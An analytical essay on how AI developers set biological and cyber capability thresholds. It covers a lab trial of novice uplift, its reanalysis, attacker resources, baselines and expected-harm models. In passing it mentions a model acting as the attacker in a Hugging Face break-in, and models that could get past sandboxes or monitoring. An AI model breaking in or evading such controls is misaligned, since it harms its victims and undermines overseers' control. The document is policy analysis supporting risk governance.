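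Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with both a moderate reduction in success and a success rate more than two and a half times as high. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, once they had seen how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

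The analysis that gave 1.42 for a hypothetical average task gave 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Using 1.42 for each of the three core tasks in the product rule would wrongly suggest that models nearly triple a novice's chance of finishing, because the actual sequence included DNA assembly, the one task that fewer people finished with models than without.

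### Why the two studies do not conflict

The 4.7 is for a written document, while the 5.2% is for physical work, which a participant could get wrong even with good instructions. Under the product rule, a large gain in writing can produce only a small gain in overall success. Suppose models raise the share of people with a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, and one in ten of those people can carry it out. Overall success rises from 2% to 5.4%. With 77 people in each group, that is a difference between one or two successes and about four, which a trial of that size can't reliably tell apart from luck.

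Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, many more than did. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require over 600 participants, about four times as many as they had.

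The UK AI Security Institute reports better results for novices in its own laboratory studies. It says novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't measure uplift because there is no success rate for people working without a model, and the heavy users may have been more determined. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between model use and success at growing cells, the task on which they had enough successes to look for one.

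### Bad advice and newer models

Some failures in the trial were unrelated to manual skill. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND shows how much such errors may have mattered. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose which pieces to join and by what method, a step that required no laboratory work.

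Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues worked out from the participants' notebooks that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

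Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful in the laboratory too. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

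Better advice should raise the success rate, but only another trial can show by how much. Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected from biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After learning the results of the 2025 trial, the respondents gave a median forecast of the model group's success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis came out, and might now give higher ones.

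### Participants and attackers

A developer who uses such a trial to set a capability threshold assumes that the participants resemble the people it is worried about. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They were paid by the hour, couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work. A determined attacker could work longer, take a course or recruit someone with experience.

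In other ways the participants' task was easier than an attacker's would be. They had free use of a fully equipped laboratory with the necessary materials in stock, and they didn't have to hide their work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project by themselves.

The most important difference may be expertise. In a post for METR, one of the trial's organisers notes that it directly addressed only one threat, a novice who tries to use AI for laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. Novices matter mainly because there are so many of them. METR (2026) expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. The trial is therefore more relevant to a threshold like Anthropic's CB-1, which concerns non-novel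 weapons, than to CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It included no one like the well-equipped attacker who gained most from the model in the invented example.

Parry and colleagues provide some evidence that forecasters think the same way. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. A fivefold uplift for novices thus multiplied the forecast by only about 2.3. This would make sense if novices accounted for about a third of the risk, though the forecasters may have reasoned differently. The question also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with what a novice can learn from a model.

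Novices can also learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people who rely on inexperience as a safeguard lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition.

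Most of those students had teachers. The trial tested what people can do without them, and its results support only part of the argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn the necessary skills from a mentor. Inexperience was therefore a weak barrier to that task. But over 90% failed to complete the core sequence of three tasks within eight weeks, so inexperience was a strong barrier to completing all three in that time, though it may be weaker for someone who has a year.

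### From written work to physical work

Written tests are much cheaper to repeat than laboratory trials, so developers have a strong reason to use them to estimate physical ability. The forecasts made before the trial show how misleading this can be. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core sequence. Virologists, who knew the work best, expected 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they too overestimated how much models would help.

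Hong and colleagues suggest that specialists write test questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, while novices can do neither. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong.

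Laboratory automation could let written instructions replace some manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of biological skills relevant to security, had an OpenAI model write instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. An attacker who could use such a robot would need less manual skill, and the model's ability to write instructions would matter more. But the attacker would first need access to the robot, and somebody would still have to supply it with materials. Automation would therefore replace part of the skill barrier with an equipment barrier, which might be higher or lower.

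### Barriers that fall together

Multiplying the probabilities of clearing each barrier, as people sometimes do, underestimates the danger when the same attackers tend to clear all of them. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers can obtain materials, 10% can do the laboratory work and 10% can manage delivery. Multiplying these gives one person in 1,000 who can do all three. But if the same 10% can do all three because they belong to a well-equipped organisation, the correct figure is one in ten, which is 100 times higher.

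The product rule avoids this error if each probability refers to a particular kind of attacker who has completed the earlier stages. Such probabilities are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own model of cyberattacks leaves out correlations between stages and uses the same probabilities for attackers of every skill level. They consider the evidence in biology too thin to support any numerical threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't provide the missing probabilities, because participants worked on separate tasks and never combined them into a complete project.

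Releasing a single model may weaken several barriers at once if it helps with planning, troubleshooting and finding suppliers. In the example, doubling the poorly equipped attacker's chance of success at each of the four stages would raise the overall chance 16-fold, from 0.0006 to 0.0096. The attacker would still probably fail, but an evaluator who had tested only the planning stage would have reported a twofold uplift.

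### Screening by suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequence and the customer's identity. This supplier screening is a barrier at the materials stage, and it appeals to people worried about AI because good advice from a model doesn't remove it. The US government published a screening framework in 2023, and in 2026 CSIS complained that an update due the previous August was still unfinished. That complaint now seems out of date, since Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise from biosecurity experts".

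How much such rules help depends on the suppliers they don't reach. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting an order past a careful supplier and a 0.5 chance with a careless one. By the rule for alternative routes, the chance of succeeding with at least one is 0.55. If the careful supplier cuts the attacker's chance there from 0.1 to 0.01, the overall chance falls only to 0.505. If the careless supplier instead cuts its figure from 0.5 to 0.1, the overall chance falls to 0.19.

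Screening also does little to stop attackers who don't need an outside supplier, such as an insider who already has the materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction. The analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter.

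Hong and colleagues provided the materials, so their trial can't show whether screening works. If a novice had a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of obtaining materials, a developer might reasonably estimate a 0.5% chance of managing both. But if screening then failed completely, the novice's overall chance would rise tenfold to 5% without any change in the model, and the developer might not find out.

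### Two readings of a null result

The trial can be read as showing that novices were less dangerous than people had feared. The participants had a laboratory, materials and models with the safety classifiers off, and over 90% still failed. Even the top of the interval for a typical task, 2.62, is well below what some written tests had suggested. Most of the forecasters were surprised. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of them again, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. On this reading, a developer who had withheld a mid-2025 model because it scored well on biology questions would have given those scores too much weight.

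The other reading is that the trial was too small and too early to be reassuring. It would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at nearly every step, and some failed because of bad advice that newer models don't give. METR adds that novices may take time to learn how to use a model well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

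The first reading is reasonable for the models and people in the trial, so very large uplift for unaided novices in mid-2025 is unlikely. It doesn't justify assuming that a 2026 model gives novices no significant help, and it provides almost no evidence about experts. The 6.6% success rate without models is the result most likely to remain useful, because it doesn't depend on which model is current. Researchers can compare the results of future trials with that figure if the participants and tasks are similar.

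The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes running about two such trials a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each release. It also proposes building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. METR accepts that this approach makes sense only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out models with open weights.

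## How developers' thresholds describe the attacker

Laboratory trials take longer than developers usually wait between releases, so developers judge most new models against thresholds they wrote in advance. Some thresholds specify the attacker's education or budget, while others describe only what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic was considering another revision in November to preserve human control over AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but doesn't appear to have published it by December. When Anterola and colleagues compared the companies'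 wording in July 2026, they used the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline for uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
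| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or a model working without human help | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, High and Critical | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, biology | "Low to medium resourced actors" | See the cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | No generative AI |

A developer doesn't always have to withhold a model that crosses one of these thresholds. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, constant searches for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it says it will halt development until it has worked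 out what those safeguards should be.

### Thresholds that specify the attacker's means

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't say how much money or time these people have, or whether they have a laboratory. If a model could help a graduate with $100,000 for equipment but not one with $5,000, the definition wouldn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

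For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a much better-equipped attacker, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The model would let this team design a new chemical or biological agent and take the project through to deployment without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team already has nearly everything on CSIS's ladder except scarce expertise.

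Expense is therefore a weak reason for deciding that a model falls short of CB-2. A team with $5 million can afford to spend $200,000 running the model. But Anthropic doesn't assume unlimited resources, because it wants to cover the kind of team that real attackers could assemble. Such a team couldn't carry out a project that needed a billion dollars of computing.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a limit on the price of the model's work. One way to cross it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This limit makes sense for a company that could hire people instead. It would make less sense in CB-2, because a group planning a biological attack can't openly recruit specialists, so a model that cost ten times a specialist's salary might still be the cheapest help the group could get.

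Google DeepMind's biology threshold covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". The 2024 version, quoted by Karnofsky (2024) in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The change shifted the emphasis from skill to resources. A trained scientist with a small budget isn't a non-expert but may well count as a low-resourced actor. People like this may gain more from a model than novices do, so the newer wording seems better. It is also vaguer, since "resourced" could refer to money, equipment, staff or all three.

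### Thresholds that describe only the model

OpenAI takes a different approach to cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

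This wording specifies the target and how independently the model must work, but not who is using the model, what they can spend or what they could do without it. Evaluators therefore don't have to guess how rich or skilled criminals are. The wording also covers attacks in which the model itself is the attacker, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's related reason for its High threshold is that a model that could get past sandboxes or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to control every other risk.

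The definition of Critical also omits price. A model that finds a working exploit for $500 and one that needs $5 million could both satisfy it, although the first would put such attacks within reach of far more people. Evaluators have to decide what price to count when they choose a token budget, and the framework gives them only general guidance. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get the AI to do. It uses the most capable settings, the best available software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it treats the result as a lower bound on capability. It says tests of a model whose weights it intends to release should reflect that attackers could train the model further.

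Cost also affects which dangers OpenAI sets thresholds for. A danger must be "net new", which means that existing tools, such as those of 2021, would not already let the same attacker cause the same harm at the same scale and "for that cost". If a government could already carry out an attack for $10 million, and a model lets a criminal group do it for $10,000, the danger can count as net new because of the lower cost. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which Karnofsky also quotes, listed "lowering costs" among the ways a model could increase catastrophic risk.

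OpenAI stopped treating nuclear weapons as a tracked category in 2025, partly because an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment as well as classified expertise. But its main stated reason was that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It moved the subject to a list of areas for further research and continued to train its models to refuse dangerous requests.

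Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also doesn't describe the attacker, but it is defined by the outcome. A model crosses it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Price matters here because it affects how many people attack. Suppose a model can automate an attack that does $1 million of damage. If each successful attack costs $50,000 and 20 groups are willing to pay for one, the extra harm is $20 million. If the price falls to $500 and 5,000 groups pay, the extra harm is $5 billion, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

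Google had earlier used a more direct measure of cost. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it considered whether a model could help cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. This is easier to test than expected harm, but the effect of a tenfold reduction depends on the starting cost. Cutting the cost of an attack from $100 million to $10 million helps a few governments and very large criminal groups, while cutting it from $10,000 to $1,000 may add thousands of potential attackers.

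### Weighing the barriers after the test

Under Meta's framework, once assessors have tested a model, they can consider attackers' monetary costs and whether attackers could get materials and laboratories. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that falling costs may weaken this barrier.

The argument for this approach is that barriers differ between harmful tasks. Two models might each give flawless instructions for making a weapon, but one weapon might require a small workshop and the other an industrial plant. A threshold based only on the quality of the instructions would treat the models alike. An assessor who considers the particular weapon can distinguish between them, and can use the latest prices instead of those the company assumed when it wrote its framework.

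But the assessor makes this judgment when the company already has a finished model and wants to release it. Almost any dangerous task is expensive or difficult for somebody, so an assessor who wants a reason to approve a model can usually find one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most left major decisions open with phrases such as "as appropriate". They argue that this flexibility may be practical when so much is uncertain, but makes a company's decisions hard for outsiders to predict or check. Considering likelihood when setting the threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would avoid much of the problem.

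A company could keep the flexibility but limit the discretion by publishing the barrier it is relying on and the point at which it would restrict the model. For example, it might release a model because the harmful task requires $2 million of equipment, and commit to restricting the model if that cost falls below $200,000. Someone would have to monitor the price. The commitment wouldn't work for open weights, because the company can't restrict them after release.

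### The choice of baseline

Whether a model provides significant uplift depends on what the attacker is assumed to have without it. OpenAI's threshold for High biological capability compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Google DeepMind, at least for cyberattacks, compares the model with no generative AI. These baselines probably give similar results for a 2026 model, since the models of 2023 were so much weaker. A baseline that includes every model now on the market can give a very different result.

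Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI. Four companies then release models in turn, each raising the chance by another percentage point. Each company has promised not to release a model that adds more than 1.5 points.

| Model | Attacker's chance of success | Gain over no AI | Gain over the best model on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Company B's | 3% | 2 points | 1 point |
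| Company C's | 4% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Company D's | 5% | 4 points | 1 point |

If the companies measure uplift against no AI, only company A can release its model without further safeguards. If they measure it against models already on the market, all four can, and the attacker's chance of success rises fivefold even though every company has kept its promises. The same could happen with a single company's successive releases, as the ratings of GPT-2's writing showed. It is harder to stop with several companies, because none of them controls the baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

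OpenAI's framework contains a limited version of this rule. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent a quick race to the bottom, but they tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful rival. If that rival blocks 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 60% and still have the stronger safeguards, so only the condition about overall risk could prevent the change.

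The argument for a market baseline is that it shows what a company's own decision would change. Once company B has released its model, company C can keep the attacker's chance from rising from 3% to 4% by withholding its own, but it can't bring the chance back down to 1%. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument to explain why its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

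This argument works only if attackers can use the rival's model. Anyone who can afford the hardware can run a model with open weights, so it belongs in their baseline. If a rival offers its model only to vetted companies, that model doesn't belong in a novice's baseline, though it may belong in that of a state that can steal an account. Availability can also change. If company B tightens its safeguards next month, company C will have justified its release by comparison with a danger that no longer exists.

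Fixed baselines have their own problems. Nobody can now run a trial in which people have only the tools of 2021, because the internet and laboratory equipment have changed since then. The closest substitute is a group with access only to the internet, like the one in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Also, once every leading model is far above a threshold with a fixed baseline, the threshold no longer helps a developer decide which models need stricter treatment.

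The gain over what is already on the market is informative when deciding on a single release, but judging whether the industry as a whole has gone too far requires the gain over no AI. A developer could report both. In the example, company D would then have to admit that its one-point addition had brought the total increase to four points.

### Decisions made before a threshold was clearly crossed

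Developers have often added safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, set below its main threshold. Newman and colleagues quote Google as saying it had sped up its work on safeguards because a revised model might reach the main threshold within months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections although it wasn't sure the model required them.

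OpenAI did something similar that December, planning as though each new model could pose a High risk, according to *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It immediately extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

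On 18 August some of Astra's training and testing was running under the strictest security controls, while much of the rest was still on hold. The framework prescribes a complete halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI didn't classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. There it summarised the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. It released the model later that month with extra safeguards. By acting on suspicion, OpenAI had stronger protection in place for more than three weeks before it confirmed the danger.

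Anthropic says that CB-1, one of its biological thresholds, is hard to judge, and it concedes in its policy that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Although it had concluded that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, Anthropic added protections against the development of novel weapons.

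These statements can both be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist throughout the project. Suppose a well-resourced team has a 0.2 chance of completing each of four stages: design, testing, formulation and dissemination. Its overall chance is 0.0016. A model that raised the chance to 0.8 for every stage except formulation would bring the overall chance to about 0.10, or 64 times what it was. The team would still need a specialist for formulation, so Anthropic could correctly say that the model had not crossed CB-2, even though expected harm had also risen 64-fold.

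Nobody could measure such chances as neatly as the example implies, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5 provides uplift on that scale. But the example shows why a developer might reasonably restrict a model that falls short of CB-2. Describing the attacker specifically doesn't prevent this problem, which comes from how much the model has to do for that attacker.

It can also be hard to tell which wording a company applied. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons since the previous report. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June and published its current policy in July, so someone who checks the June finding against the July wording may be using the wrong test.

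### Warning levels below the threshold

One proposal would keep thresholds like CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. A developer would commit in advance to specific safeguards at each level. Whether a model had reached a level would depend on results the developer can collect, such as how much faster people complete a harmless laboratory task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work.

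The proposal addresses an imbalance in the evidence. A developer can't ethically test whether a model would help someone make and release a real weapon, so it relies on tests of separate steps. It needs strong evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but a single step where the model fails or the evidence is unclear is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Even an honest assessor will therefore tend to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A warning level that depends on a single step would make partial evidence count in favour of action.

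Google's early warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can operate something like this warning level. It might be useful in cases like Mythos 5, where Anthropic added the protections voluntarily. The definition of CB-2 doesn't require Anthropic to do the same for its next model if the results are similar. With a warning level, outsiders could check whether Anthropic had added the protections again.

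The proposal's weakness is that progress on one step may have little effect on the danger. In the earlier example, even tripling the poorly equipped attacker's chance of completing the planning stage barely changed the overall chance of success. A warning based on planning alone would lead a developer to restrict many models for little benefit. Developers might then set the level so high that it gave little warning.

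Each level would therefore have to specify the attacker as well as the step. A developer might require extra protections if trained biologists from another field, working in a fully equipped laboratory, can complete a safe substitute for a difficult task in half the usual time with the model's help. Those participants already have most of what an attacker needs, so a large improvement in their performance would be more alarming than the same improvement among novices, though it would also be more expensive to measure.

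### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky proposed tripwires in 2024, while he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A tripwire is a capability that would oblige a developer to have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. He looked for dangers with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He called the result a sketch, and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

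Most of his six tripwires state what the attacker or user already has:

| Area | Starting point | What the model would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | A person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money | Advice as good as a human expert's, giving a substantial chance of success |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Several moderately resourced state programmes | Results at least as good as those of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 |
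| Cyber operations | A moderately resourced state programme | Technical ability equal to that of the leading intelligence services |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Not stated | A dramatic increase in the rate of discovery |
| Persuasion | Professional campaigners | A dramatic increase in the effect of each dollar spent |
| AI research | A top AI company | The work of its main research teams at similar total cost, or dramatically faster progress |

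Karnofsky's tripwire for basic weapons resembles CB-1, but it specifies time and money, which Anthropic's wording does not. It also requires a substantial chance of success, so a model that raises a novice's chance from one in a million to three in a million would not meet it. His tripwire for advanced weapons concerns a state programme, whereas CB-2 covers any sufficiently funded team. A private group with $5 million might therefore come under CB-2 but not under Karnofsky's tripwire.

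The tripwire for basic weapons also limits how much the attacker can spend, while the one for persuasion is based on a change in price. If changing one person's vote through advertising costs $100 and a model can do it for $5, the model may have crossed the tripwire, even though campaigners could always have bought the same result. Using a change in price suits harms that people can already buy, and it doesn't require deciding who the attacker is. It works less well for a pandemic weapon, which has no market price to compare.

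Karnofsky recognises that these dangers depend on more than AI. For example, effective restrictions on ordering synthetic DNA could reduce the danger from a model that had crossed the tripwire for basic weapons. He still thinks developers should prepare for the world as it is, since a model might gain these abilities before the restrictions are in place. This seems right for barriers that don't yet exist, but it leaves open how much weight developers should give to barriers that already work.

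He pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest and most realistic tests that are practical to run. For basic weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. For advanced weapons, he points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Anthropic describes a very similar team in CB-2.

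Developers can then use cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. A model that fails a cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous capability. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly, because no better test remains. This partly corrects the imbalance in the evidence, since a developer could no longer cite an untested step as a reason for doing nothing.

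The plan has become harder to follow since 2024 because leading models now do well on many of the cheap tests. Developers therefore need the expensive ones more often, and these can be slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues, the closest thing so far to a limit eval for novices, took eight weeks of laboratory sessions, not counting preparation and analysis. A developer with a model ready for release would have to wait for such a trial, restrict the model in the meantime, or release it on weaker evidence. Karnofsky's tripwires specify what to test for, but not which of these options to choose.

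## Thresholds calculated from expected harm

Karnofsky selected dangers by how much damage they could do, then described the abilities that might cause it. A developer can make the link between abilities and damage explicit by deciding how much risk is acceptable and calculating how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds that limit.

### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds in this way because a company that writes a threshold without estimating harm may restrict a harmless ability, overlook a dangerous one, or tolerate far more harm in one area than in another. For example, if its cyber threshold allowed an expected 100 deaths a year and its biology threshold allowed one, moving some safety work from biology to cyber might save lives. Nobody could tell that from two descriptions of what a model can do, but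 stating both limits in expected deaths would make the difference obvious.

Fixing the limit beforehand stops a company from adjusting it to suit a finished model. But Koessler and colleagues admit that a company that can't move the limit may be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead. One remedy they suggest is to have a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack. An assessor who considers only how attackers obtain materials, for example, can't easily steer the total towards a convenient answer.

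Someone still has to choose the limit, and the limits in other industries vary. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators also differ in how they treat large disasters. A limit on expected deaths treats a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths the same as one certain death, so each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability tenfold. Under the Dutch nuclear rules, the same rise cuts it a hundredfold. They allow a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000.

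Koessler and colleagues think estimates of such probabilities should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because AI has caused few incidents on which to base the estimates.

### Where attackers' means enter

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues turned this approach into a calculation. They wanted a minimum standard that outsiders could apply to every company. For each type of attack, they use the formula for expected harm:

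expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They estimate this with and without the model, and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply by an exposure factor for the release condition:

added harm = exposure factor × (expected harm with the model − expected harm without it)

The exposure factor is 1 for public paid access. It is lower when the developer restricts access, and higher for open weights because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

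Money affects the number of attempts, while skill, equipment and materials affect the probability of success. The exposure factor covers an attacker's access to the model. An attacker's resources can also affect the harm per success, since a larger group can exploit more victims after a break-in.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to carry out an attack. Of these, 900 can spend $1,000 each, 90 can spend $50,000 each and 10 can spend $1 million each. If an attempt costs $20,000, only 100 of them can afford one. If the price falls to $500, all 1,000 can. Assume that everyone who can afford an attempt makes one a year, with a 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage. Expected harm then rises from $10 million to $100 million a year, although the model is no more capable.

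The rise is larger if attackers spend everything they have. Their combined budgets pay for 680 attempts at $20,000 each, or 30,800 at $500 each, about 45 times as many. The 900 poorest attackers make only 1,800 of those 30,800 attempts. Most of the increase comes from people who could already afford the attack, so a developer who counted only the newly enabled attackers would miss it.

A developer that vets its users loses less protection when the price falls. Suppose vetting keeps out 99% of the poorest group and 90% of the middle group, but none of the 10 richest attackers, who can set up a convincing company. With one attempt each, 19 people can attack at $20,000 and 28 can attack at $500. The tenfold rise shrinks to about 1.5-fold because vetting and price keep out mostly the same people, though neither keeps out the richest attackers.

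Anterola and colleagues don't include a price in their own calculation. They divide attackers into five tiers by sophistication and assume how many extra attempts the model would cause from each tier. Anyone who expected the inference cost to fall tenfold would have to decide separately how much to raise those numbers.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack.

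For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $80 billion of harm a year. They assumed that the model would lead to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these extra attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion of harm. The table groups their results by tier.

| Main types of attack in the tier | Harm without the model | Added harm, public access | Exposure factor, trusted access | Added harm, trusted access |
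|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $0.03 billion |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 0.005 | $0.12 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $0.16 billion |
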